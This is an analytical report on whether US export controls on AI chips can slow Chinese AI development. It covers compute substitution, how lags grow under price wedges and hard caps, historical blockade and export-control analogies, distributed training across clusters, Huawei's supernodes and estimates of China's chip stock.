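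In Tadepalli's model, substituting research effort for chips becomes harder as AI systems take over research tasks, because the research then runs on chips too. A developer with a fixed number of chips can give its AI researchers more kinds of work, but each task gets less computing power. Unless the AI systems also become more efficient, the total amount of research soon stops growing. The developer can still hire people, but the cheapest research effort increasingly requires chips.

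### Covering a tenfold gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) addresses this question more directly. It examines three possible remedies for a developer with a tenth of its rivals' computing power, considering Chinese companies and developers of open models.

A developer short of chips can try to invent better algorithms than its rivals. The shortage gives it a reason to try risky ideas that save computing power, and DeepSeek has found several. But AI companies spend most of their computing power on experiments, so the shortage also slows the search for better algorithms. Henry Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* describes research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that matter most for large models are the ones that take the most computing power to find and check.

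Copying an advance takes fewer resources than inventing it. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers, several other companies built their own within months. But a copy still needs a new training run of perhaps three months. The leaders keep advancing during that time, and they can copy too.

Distillation, or training a model on the answers of a stronger one, looks more promising. Epoch AI's evidence is patchy, as the author admits, but it suggests that distillation can cut the computing power needed for broadly similar abilities severalfold. One open model, Olmo 3, outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth of the data, though distillation was only part of the reason. However, much smaller models lose many of the stronger model's abilities, and a leading company can keep its best model to itself.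 Overall, Epoch AI guesses that a tenfold gap is too large to close in these ways, though a big algorithmic breakthrough could change that.

A developer can also make up for missing chips by training for longer. A cluster a third as large can do the same work in three times as long, so a 90-day training run would take about nine months. Epoch AI estimates elsewhere that runs longer than about nine months are no longer worthwhile, and its trend suggests that the leading developers will reach that length around 2027. They could then no longer make up for missing chips by extending a single run.

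Combining these remedies might well reduce a tenfold shortage to a twofold or threefold one. That is much better than an elasticity of zero would allow, but the gain happens only once, which matters a lot if the gap is widening.

### From missing chips to years of delay

Measuring the disadvantage as a lag makes the two models easier to compare. The lag is the time since the leading developers had as much computing power as the restricted developer has now. The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

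Suppose the leaders' computing power grows fourfold every year. A restricted developer always has the same budget as the leaders but pays five times as much for each unit of computing power, so it always has a fifth of what they have. The leaders had that amount about 1.2 years earlier (log 5/log 4). Because both sides' computing power quadruples each year, the lag stays at 1.2 years.

Now suppose the developer starts level with the leaders but faces a ceiling that only doubles each year. After one year the leaders have four units and the developer has two, which the leaders had six months before. After two years the leaders have sixteen and the developer has four, a lag of one year, so the lag grows by half a year every year. In general, if the frontier grows g-fold a year and the ceiling h-fold, the lag grows by 1 − log h/log g years annually, or by a full year if the ceiling doesn't rise.

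The table starts both cases from the same fivefold gap.

| Years from the start | Gap under the wedge | Lag under the wedge | Gap under the ceiling | Lag under the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 times | 1.2 years | 5 times | 1.2 years |
| 2 | 5 times | 1.2 years | 20 times | 2.2 years |
| 4 | 5 times | 1.2 years | 80 times | 3.2 years |

For buyers with equal budgets, this ceiling is equivalent to a price ratio that doubles every year.

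Fourfold growth is a reasonable round number for 2026. Epoch AI finds that the computing power behind the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while its *Our latest work* page reports that spending on computing power is growing fourfold at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. At fivefold growth, the wedge means a lag of one year and the ceiling adds almost seven months a year. But the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year. The leading companies have grown faster by taking a larger share of the total, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out that this can't continue for long. If their growth slowed to 2.5-fold, the wedge would mean a lag of nearly 1.8 years, while the ceiling would add only three months a year.

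The assumption of equal budget growth matters a lot here. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 49% more performance each year, so fourfold annual growth in computing power requires spending to grow about 2.7-fold each year, or about 52-fold in four years. A Chinese developer whose income grows more slowly will keep falling further behind even if export controls only raise the price of chips, and from outside this would look much like a hard cap.

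Algorithmic progress shortens all of these lags if the restricted developer can share in it. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of *a* each year, the lag in ability is log(gap)/(log *g* + log *a*). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) gives about 3 as the standard older estimate of *a*. With that value, the fivefold wedge causes a lag of eight months instead of fourteen, and the ceiling adds a little over three months a year instead of six. The paper's own analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 suggests a value between 16 and 60. At 16, the wedge causes a lag of less than five months, and the ceiling adds two months a year.

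Faster progress makes the controls matter less whether they act as a price increase or a hard cap, but under a hard cap the lag keeps growing. The high figures are also very uncertain, and the range given for the following year is 2 to 200. They measure how quickly developers catch up with abilities that somebody already has, so a follower benefits from that speed only after a leader has developed the ability.

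The lag grows much faster if the developer has to find its own algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that algorithms improve only through experiments, which need computing power. In its model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of ability, measured by the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete. Computing power that doubles every year grows at half the rate of computing power that quadruples, since quadrupling takes two doublings. The ceiling would therefore add the full half year of lag every year, even after counting better algorithms.

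As evidence, they show that task length rises with training computing power roughly as the theory requires in two families of models, each containing models of different sizes that share the same algorithms. They do not regard this as decisive. Their model leaves out researchers, partly for simplicity, and assumes that task length grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. In the figures Tadepalli cites, task length doubled every 196 days over the whole period but every 131 days since 2023.

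Most developers have access to some, but not all, of other developers' algorithms. Even published algorithms may help a small cluster less than a large one. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* finds that algorithmic efficiency improved only about half as fast for a small, fixed amount of computing power, and that nearly all of that improvement came from one change in network design.

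### Fissile material or ball bearings?

Fissile material is the standard example of an input that nothing can replace. A nuclear weapon needs a minimum quantity of enriched uranium or plutonium, and extra engineers can't make up for a shortage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments should treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. They reason that the amount of computing power determines what an AI system can do, much as the amount of fissile material determines a bomb's yield. They mainly want to keep chips away from terrorists and small hostile states, and they hope China will guard its own stock for the same reason.

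Their evidence is that computing power and benchmark performance are over 95% correlated, and that AI companies spend far more on computing power than on researchers. These facts show that chips are important, but not that they are irreplaceable. Companies with more chips usually also have more researchers and better data, so the correlation across models would be high whether σ was 0.5 or 2. Measuring substitution requires cases where one input changes and the other doesn't.

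The American economist Mancur Olson reached nearly the opposite view of essential goods by studying wartime blockades and bombing. A VoxEU column on his work describes the best-known case. In 1943 American bombers largely destroyed the factories around Schweinfurt that held about half of Germany's capacity to make ball bearings, which every tank and aircraft needed. German arms production hardly changed, because many machines worked just as well with plain bearings and the government quickly moved workers and equipment into rebuilding the capacity it still needed.

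Olson blamed the planners' models, which assumed that each product needs its inputs in fixed proportions. That assumption sets the elasticity of substitution at zero, which makes every input essential. Olson later studied Britain, which imported nearly two thirds of its calories before the Second World War. By 1942 its food imports had fallen to half their rate in the first months of the war, yet people ate about as many calories per head as before. A rich country uses any good for some vital purposes and many trivial ones, and it gives up the trivial ones first.

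A national chip shortage may not affect the most important projects for some time, because China can move chips from advertising, video recommendations or consumer chatbots to a leading model. A country may therefore face a cap on its total chips before that cap limits its best AI system.

Olson thought blockades could work, but that they failed when the target was rich and lost only part of its supply. German oil in 1944 was a counter-example. Germany had already replaced natural oil with synthetic fuel made from coal, but it lost access to Romania's oilfields in August, and Allied bombing cut its synthetic production. By December its army was planning an offensive that depended on capturing enemy fuel. Mark Harrison's *Economic Warfare* (2023) gives a more complicated account, in which large stocks delayed the effect, Germany repaired its plants faster than the Allies expected, and British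 investigators gave more of the credit to the bombing of the railways. In either account, Germany had run out of substitutes because its synthetic fuel plants were also under attack.

Harrison finds more broadly that economic warfare is slow but eventually powerful. The blockade of Germany in the First World War did not become comprehensive until 1917. Germans replaced cotton with flax and wood fibre, imported nitrates with synthetic ones, and coffee with ground acorns. But by 1917 and 1918 they were close to their limit, and hunger was widespread.

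Critics of the nuclear comparison make some of Olson's points about AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no equivalent of uranium, since smugglers move chips, better algorithms save computing power, and Chinese manufacturers will learn to make what they can't buy. It adds that a country either has a nuclear weapon or doesn't, whereas AI becomes gradually more useful. These arguments are persuasive against the idea that controls can shut a country out completely, but weaker against the idea that controls can make it fall further and further behind, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The commentary also accepts that controls gain time.

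From 1949, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to keep advanced technology from the Soviet Union. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for China, reports a 1978 estimate by the Pentagon official in charge that the controls contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. The CIA found soon afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. The study also attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that could not make good use of the technology it did obtain, a handicap China doesn't share. Lawfare goes further and suggests that denying China technology pushed it to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient AI industry. This is the adaptation Olson described, but the commentary relies heavily on the popularity of Chinese models on one platform, which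 depends on price as much as ability.

On balance, chips look more like oil than like uranium or ball bearings. Developers can economise on them considerably, but several of the substitutes, including experiments and AI researchers, use chips themselves. An important difference from Olson's wartime cases is that the computing power a leading model needs keeps multiplying, whereas Britain's need for calories stayed the same throughout the war.

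Suppose that training one such model takes 5% of a country's chips today, that the requirement grows fourfold each year, and that a ceiling allows the country's stock to only double each year. The share of the stock needed for training then doubles annually, to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. The government can find enough chips for four years by cutting less important uses, but a few months into the fifth year, training one model would take every chip in the country.

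## Can many weaker or scattered chips replace one large cluster?

A country can put its whole stock of chips into one training run only if the chips can work on it together. Its total number of chips limits how much computing it can do in a year, but the amount it can put into a single model before rivals move on to newer models depends on its largest usable cluster. A developer with weak or scattered chips needs more of them and better networking to compensate, and both become harder to provide as the cluster grows.

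### How a training run is split across chips

In each training step, a model processes a batch of text and predicts what comes next. The software compares the predictions with the real text and calculates a gradient for every weight, which shows how to adjust that weight to reduce the error. It then updates the weights. A long run can take hundreds of thousands of steps, which have to happen in order because each one starts from the weights that the previous one produced.

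The simplest way to use many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the batch. At the end of each training step, the groups average their gradients so that the copies stay identical. At two bytes per gradient, a model with a trillion weights has 2 terabytes of gradients, which each group has to share with the others at every step.

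A model of this size is also too big for one chip. During training, each weight takes about 16 bytes, including its gradient and the running averages that guide the updates, so a trillion weights need 16 terabytes. Nvidia's B200, a widely used chip from the generation after the H100, has less than 0.2 terabytes of memory. Each copy of the model therefore needs more than 80 chips, and engineers have two main ways to divide the model among them.

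Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a few of the model's layers, and each chip passes its results to the next. Tensor parallelism splits the tables of numbers inside each layer, so the chips have to combine partial results several times per layer. A model with 100 layers therefore needs hundreds of exchanges in a single step, and the calculation has to wait for most of them.

Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within a server or a small group of servers, where the links are fastest, and use data parallelism across the rest of the cluster. Weaker chips make this harder because each copy of the model needs more of them. If a copy needs four times as many chips, more of the frequent exchanges between them have to cross the slower links between servers.

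### Why output grows more slowly than the number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a cluster's rated speed that goes into useful training calculations. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta reported utilisation of 43% on 8,192 H100s and 41% on 16,384. Meta attributed the drop to keeping the total batch the same size while doubling the number of copies of the model, which left each copy with half as much text to process in each training step.

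Splitting the same batch among more copies of the model leaves pipelined chips idle for a larger share of the time. If a copy has *p* stages and processes its share of the batch in *m* portions, the chips in a basic pipeline are idle for (*p* − 1)/(*m* + *p* − 1) of the time while the pipeline fills and empties. With 16 stages and 64 portions, that is 19%. If the developer quadruples the number of copies without enlarging the batch, each copy gets only 16 portions and the idle share rises to 48%. Better schedules reduce the idle time but don't eliminate it.

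A larger batch would keep the chips busy, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more per step. OpenAI researchers described this in 2018 with a formula: the number of steps needed is proportional to 1 + *B*c/*B*, where *B* is the batch size and *B*c is a critical size that depends on the model and the data. Quadrupling the batch from the critical size cuts the number of steps by only 37.5%. A developer who quadruples its chips to process that larger batch finishes 37.5% sooner but does two and a half times as much computing.

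Slow links between chips cause a separate loss. *一文看懂昇腾超节点* (陈, 2026), a Chinese trade article, reports simulations by Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, communication can take more than 40% of training time, and utilisation is often below 30%. Huawei addresses this with supernodes, groups of hundreds or thousands of chips with links so fast that software can treat each group as one computer. In the simulations, a cluster of 4,000-chip supernodes reached 2.75 times the utilisation of a cluster of ordinary eight-chip servers.

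These figures are hard to reconcile. If communication takes 40% of the time, removing all of it would multiply output by only about 1.67, not 2.75. Multiplying 30% by 2.75 would also give 82%, twice the 41% Meta achieved. The simulated eight-chip servers were therefore probably well below 30%. If the supernodes matched Meta, the eight-chip servers would have been at about 15%.

Interruptions also become more frequent as a cluster grows, because one broken chip can stop the whole job. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 48,000 chips would have one about every hour, and a cluster of 214,000 would have one about every 14 minutes. If each interruption stopped training for five minutes, the smaller of these two clusters would lose about 7% of its time and the larger about 26%. Developers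 can reduce the loss by keeping spare servers and saving progress more often, but they then pay for chip time that isn't spent on training.

### The chips and electricity for one large run

The number of chips a training run needs is

chips = operations ÷ (peak rate × utilisation × seconds).

A training run of 5 × 10^26 operations over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, requires a cluster that does 6.4 × 10^19 useful operations every second. Nvidia rates the B200 at 4.5 petaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, without the speedup for matrices with many zeros. The Decoder's *Huawei doubles down on scale* gives 524 exaflops for a cluster of just over 524,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, or one petaflop each. The newer Ascend 960 should reach almost two petaflops.

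The table uses 30% utilisation for all three chips. This is lower than Meta's 41% because Meta's figure was a share of the slower 16-bit rate, and developers usually reach a smaller share of the 8-bit rate. One row shows the Ascend 950DT at 15%, the rough estimate for ordinary servers.

| Chip | Rated 8-bit speed | Utilisation | Chips needed | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 4.5 petaflops | 30% | 48,000 | 85 megawatts |
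| Ascend 960 | 1.95 petaflops | 30% | 110,000 | not estimated |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 petaflop | 30% | 214,000 | 320 megawatts |
| Ascend 950DT | 1 petaflop | 15% | 429,000 | 640 megawatts |

The electricity figures leave out cooling. An eight-chip B200 server draws up to 14.3 kilowatts, or about 1.8 per chip. The Ascend 950DT figure of 1.5 kilowatts is an assumption based on Huawei's earlier 384-chip system, which drew an estimated 559 kilowatts, or about 1.5 per chip. If the newer chip draws more than that, the gap in electricity use is wider than the table shows.

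At 30% utilisation, the Huawei cluster uses about 500 million more kilowatt-hours over the 90 days than the Nvidia cluster. At an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs $40 million, which is little compared with the billions the chips cost. Getting 320 megawatts to one site is harder, because a developer may have to wait years for a grid connection.

### Huawei's large clusters

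In September 2025 Huawei (2025) announced two supernodes, the Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips and the Atlas 960 with 15,488. The company said it would meet China's demand for computing with the manufacturing processes available there, which means accepting weaker chips and connecting more of them. The trade site Converge Digest reported that the Atlas 960 was planned for the end of 2027 with a speed of 30 exaflops in 8-bit arithmetic, equal to about 6,700 B200s.

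The supernode that Huawei launched in September 2026, the Atlas 960E, is smaller than its older design. It connects up to 4,096 chips and reaches 8 exaflops, according to the company's announcement, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (newswit, 2026). Some reports still described the older design. *Представлен гигантский кластер Huawei Ascend 960 SuperPoD* (Jin, 2026) presents the new product as a system of 15,488 chips in 220 racks covering 2,200 square metres, although it also says that the new optical links join up to 4,000 processors.

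The previous generation seems to have shrunk too. *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* (董 and 白, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, lists a maximum of 1,024 chips for that generation, an eighth of the number announced in 2025. Huawei may still build the larger versions, but the 15,488-chip system was planned for 2027, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese developers could use in 2026.

Supernodes mainly compensate for the slow network links between ordinary servers. The Atlas 960E has up to one petabyte of high-bandwidth memory, enough for about 60 trillion weights at 16 bytes each, before counting the intermediate results that training also stores. One supernode could therefore hold a complete copy of a very large model. Frequent data exchanges would stay on its fast internal network, and only the gradients would need to travel between supernodes.

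Part of the improvement comes from optics. Copper cables lose signal quickly at high speeds, so Huawei converts electrical signals to light a few centimetres from the chip. It says 5,500 of its optical units replace 48,000 conventional ones and save more than 550 kilowatts per supernode. The 110,000 Ascend 960s in the table would fill 27 supernodes, saving about 15 megawatts in total. Huawei also says each supernode is available 99.8% of the time. If failures are independent, all 27 would be available at once about 95% of the time, compared with only about 61% for all the supernodes in a million-chip cluster.

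Huawei says its network is designed to join up to 512,000 chips, or a million with a more elaborate layout. The largest cluster it has described as under construction has 256,000 chips. The company told journalists it was still deploying and testing this cluster, in a session it published as *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (Media OutReach Newswire, 2026). If the chips are Ascend 950DTs running at 30% utilisation, they could complete the run of 5 × 10^26 operations in about 75 days, or 151 days at 15%. Completing it in either time would be a major achievement and would show that Chinese developers can overcome weak chips by using more of them.

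Besides electricity, a cluster of weaker chips needs space and software work. The Decoder reports that the planned cluster of 524,000 chips would cover about 64,000 square metres, roughly nine football pitches. Developers also have to adapt software written for Nvidia's chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model. TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have installed over 1,000 supernodes with the older Ascend 910C, so the basic design works. But using a supernode in a bank or a hospital doesn't show that hundreds of supernodes can train one model together.

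Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip design company HiSilicon, gave two reasons for building clusters of 256,000 chips. That size suits the models of 10 to 40 trillion weights that Liao expects six or seven Chinese laboratories to train over the next two years, and it is fairly conservative for the power supply of one campus. Seven such clusters would take 1.8 million chips. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, told the same journalists that sales depended on how many chips the company could supply.

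### Training across several sites

If one campus can't get enough electricity, a developer can split a training run across several. Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across more than one data centre, with copies of the model still exchanging gradients at every step. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had used several data centres to train GPT-4.5.

The capacity of the link between sites determines how efficiently they can train a model together. Suppose two sites each hold a copy of a model with a trillion weights, and each training step takes ten seconds of calculation. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, exchanging 2 terabytes of gradients takes 160 seconds, so the chips are idle 94% of the time. With a connection 100 times faster, the exchange takes 1.6 seconds and the chips are idle 14% of the time, or less if the exchange overlaps with the calculation.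 A developer that can lease enough optical fibre can therefore train across sites at moderate cost.

The distance between sites matters less than the capacity of the links connecting them. A signal takes about five milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre. That delay hardly affects an exchange that happens once every ten seconds, but it would make tensor parallelism impractically slow, because the chips wait for each other hundreds of times per step.

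Developers can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes in their weights since the last exchange and resume training from the same updated weights. With one exchange every 500 steps, the slow 100-gigabit connection in the example would leave the chips idle only 3% of the time.

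The copies can drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them then loses some of what each has learned. In DeepMind's first experiments, with eight small groups of chips, the method matched ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A 2025 Google study extended the tests to models of up to 10 billion weights and found that the method worked better as models grew.

Other groups have used related methods over the ordinary internet. In 2024, Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 servers across three continents. The servers spent 83 to 96% of the time computing, depending on how far apart they were. In 2026, another group trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion weights, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The training took about 5 × 10^23 operations, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token.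 That is about a thousandth of the run in the table.

These results show that slow links need not leave most chips idle. They don't show whether a model a thousand times more expensive would learn as well with rare exchanges, or whether dozens of large sites could stay coordinated through frequent failures. In a 2025 engineering estimate, Epoch AI argued that a developer could spread a 10-gigawatt run over about two dozen sites without a large increase in time or cost, but nobody had built such a system.

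Newer training methods make scattered chips more useful. When a model learns by attempting problems, each attempt can run on a separate server, which only has to send back the result and occasionally receive new weights. Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights this way in 2025 on volunteers' computers. The larger this part of training becomes, the less a developer needs all its chips in one place.

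### When networking is a ceiling and when it is a cost

A developer that can buy more chips can make up for poor networking by spending more. If utilisation falls from 30% to 15%, the developer in the table needs 429,000 Ascend chips instead of 214,000 and pays about twice as much. If it is capped at 214,000 chips, the run takes 180 days instead of 90, or the developer can do only half as much training in 90 days. Better links between chips are worth much more to a developer under a cap, because they are one of the few ways left to get more work from the same number of chips.

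Networking limits the size of a single run when additional chips no longer add useful work, even if the developer can still buy more. Suppose utilisation is 30% with 100,000 chips, 20% with 200,000 and 10% with 400,000. The first doubling raises useful output from the equivalent of 30,000 fully busy chips to 40,000, and the second adds nothing. A better algorithm may raise this limit, as may a larger model, which gives each chip more to calculate between data exchanges.

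A second kind of hard cap applies when a developer can't get the parts or the power at any price. The United States could refuse to sell network equipment, but this limits the size of Chinese clusters only if Chinese companies can't make good substitutes. Huawei has decades of experience in telecommunications, and networking is its greatest strength. The power available at a single site is a firmer limit for a few years, though developers can get around much of it by paying for fast fibre between campuses.

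Chinese developers can probably bear the cost of networking for a run of 5 × 10^26 operations. The evidence is weaker for runs ten times larger. At 30% utilisation, such a run would need over two million Ascend 950DTs or about 1.1 million Ascend 960s, which exceeds even the design limit of Huawei's network.

### From slow links to limits on cluster size

The first American rules, issued in October 2022, tried to control clusters through the links between chips. A chip needed a licence if it had both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a total link speed of at least 600 gigabytes per second. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a link speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. The reasoning was that a fast chip with slow links would be useful in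 a single server but much less useful in a supercomputer.

Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's calculating speed but had less than half its link speed, at 400 gigabytes per second. Chinese engineers found ways to work around the slower links. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication, so the slower links worked like a price increase of perhaps 15 to 20%. That estimate may not hold for training runs much larger than V3's, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations, because slow links cause more trouble in larger clusters.

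In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed threshold, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also added a measure of performance density, the score divided by the area of the chip. A chip with a score of 1,600 needed a licence if its performance density was high enough. The bureau wanted to stop buyers from combining many small chips into a system as powerful as one made of banned chips.

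Nvidia then made the opposite compromise with the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has links as fast as the H100's. The run in the table would take about 724,000 H20s at 30% utilisation, 15 times the number of B200s. In April 2025 the government required a licence for the H20. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered chips that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed, so the controls again applied to links.

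All these thresholds apply to single chips, so a buyer can get around them by connecting more chips. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the controls depend on stopping buyers from combining weaker chips but include no means of doing so. Some proposals would limit the cluster directly. In 2023 the bureau asked the public for technical ways to prevent exported chips from working in the large groups that train the most capable models. In 2024 RAND researchers described one, called a fixed set, in which a chip can communicate at high speed only with a preset group of others.

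The plan's effect would depend heavily on the size of each fixed group. At 16 bytes per weight, eight H100s have enough memory to train a model of about 40 billion weights, while 256 could hold more than a trillion. With a method like DiLoCo, each group could train its own copy of the model and exchange changes with the others over a slow link, so fixing the groups would limit model size more than total computing power. A small group might be an effective ceiling, while a group of several hundred chips would mostly add cost. The plan also works only for chips whose makers cooperate, so Huawei's would be exempt.

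A rule about clusters also has to define one. Ansari describes a 2023 US order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, that required companies to report clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking above 100 gigabits per second. At 16-bit speed that is about 100,000 H100s. The order counted only the machines in a single data centre, so two linked sites with 60,000 H100s each could both have stayed below the threshold. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists how to define chip and cluster specifications for training as an unsolved problem. A draft treaty that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2025 would require monitoring of every cluster above the equivalent of 16 H100s. A limit that low is harder to evade by splitting clusters, but it would require inspections in every country that signed.

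### The supercomputer debate of the 1990s

American officials faced a similar problem thirty years earlier, when they controlled exports of supercomputers, whose power they measured in Mtops, or millions of theoretical operations per second. Manufacturers were selling office workstations by the tens of thousands, and anyone could connect these with standard network cables and free software. The Commerce Department paid for a study of whether the controls still made sense. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) asked how powerful a computer had to be for the government to still be able to keep it from other countries, and which military tasks needed more than that level of power.

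Goodman and colleagues set a lower bound for the legal limit at the power of the best machines that the government could not realistically control, including those that other countries built themselves. Whether it could control a machine depended on the machine's size, how many were in use, whether dealers sold it, and how easily a customer could add processors, among other practical matters. Some commercial servers were sold in a cheap version below the legal limit that the owner could then expand far beyond it. For these machines, Goodman and colleagues wrote, "the principal barrier to high performance is financial, not technical".

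They put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops in mid-1995 and expected it to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. Military tasks that needed somewhat more power, starting at around 7,000 Mtops, set an upper bound. A threshold between the two still made sense, but only for a short time, so they recommended a review at least once a year.

Clusters were the hardest case for export controls because a network of workstations was only as controllable as its most controllable part, and most networks had no part that could be controlled. If the lower bound had included the combined power of every possible cluster, the controls would have had no purpose. But the links between workstations were 10 to 100 times worse than those inside a supercomputer, in both capacity and delay. Clusters of up to about 16 workstations could match more integrated machines in many applications. They did well at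 tasks like image analysis, where each workstation could work alone for a long time, but poorly at weather prediction, where processors constantly need each other's results.

Goodman and colleagues therefore left clusters out of the lower bound and based it on single machines with shared memory. They also warned that better networks and software were blurring the distinction between the two, and asked for a separate study. A follow-up at the end of the decade, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that the controls were still viable but much weaker than before. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* later counted a cluster of ordinary workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer. By the mid-2000s, clusters made up more than half of the world's 500 fastest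 computers.

When training a model, as in weather prediction, the chips depend on each other's results. The 1990s experience suggests that engineers gradually remove such obstacles by improving the links between processors and by reorganising the work so that processors rely less on those links. Supernodes are an example of the first approach and DiLoCo of the second.

The supply of parts is different, however. In the 1990s a foreign laboratory could buy as many uncontrolled workstations as it could afford, so once clusters worked well, it needed only money to build one. A Chinese developer in 2026 can connect weak chips about as well as a large run requires, but it must first obtain several hundred thousand of them. Under the 1995 study's method, the lower bound for AI today would be the largest cluster China can build from its own chips and any others it can reliably get. If Huawei's 256,000-chip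 cluster performs as planned, American controls can no longer prevent one Chinese run of 5 × 10^26 operations, though they may still limit how many such runs China can do at once.

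## How many AI chips can Chinese companies get, and how fast can that number grow?

By early 2026 Chinese companies had access to AI chips equal to roughly 2.8 million H100s, with more than a third of that computing power in data centres outside China. They get chips through Chinese production, legal imports, smuggling and remote access. At the end of 2026, paying more gets them few extra chips from Chinese factories within a year and hardly any through licensed imports of Nvidia's stronger chips, but it still gets them more from smugglers. Until November, it also got them more from foreign data centres, which analysts had expected to grow very fast.

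### The stock in early 2026

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up the chips from each source, using sales data where they exist and a simulation where they don't. The simulation draws a value for each uncertain quantity at random from a plausible range, adds up the results, and repeats this 200,000 times. Each range in the table should have a 90% chance of containing the true figure.

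| Source | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese production | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

ChinaTalk also estimated the stock from the computing power needed to train and run China's models, and again reached 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the second estimate depends on an assumption about how much the chips are used. ChinaTalk calculated a minimum of 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that the stock as a whole is in use only 20% of the time. Assuming 40% would give 1.4 million.

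According to an official Chinese speech cited by a reader of the first article, China had 1.59 million petaflops of AI computing power at the end of 2025. If that means 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100s. This is close to the 1.8 million total for ChinaTalk's three sources of computing power inside China, although officials may not have counted smuggled chips.

### Chinese production

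Huawei accounts for more than three quarters of the Chinese-made total. Epoch AI estimates that the company made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4% of what Nvidia will produce.

Much of this output depends on foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip in 2025, found processors from TSMC and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from South Korea. Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through a front company in 2024, and Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls on HBM took effect. Epoch AI expects the memory stockpile to run out in 2026. The table shows Epoch AI's estimate of where the memory for the 2026 chips comes from, and the last column applies Epoch AI's conversion rates.

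| Chip | Number made in 2026 | Memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits how many AI chips Huawei can finish in 2026, because each chip needs both a processor and memory, and memory is scarcer. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, to reach a capacity of 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, and calculated that 20,000 would be enough for millions of Ascend processors. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, used only about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. That figure should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026, but a wafer takes about five months to become part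 of a finished chip, so most of the resulting increase in finished chips will come in 2027.

Huawei has found two ways to make more chips with its supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The 950PR uses no HBM, which makes it much slower at tasks that constantly read from memory. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will sell the 950DT with 96 gigabytes of HBM instead of 144, so the same supply is enough for 50% more chips. A higher price could encourage Huawei to do more of both within a year, but it could not bring CXMT's new production lines into use much sooner.

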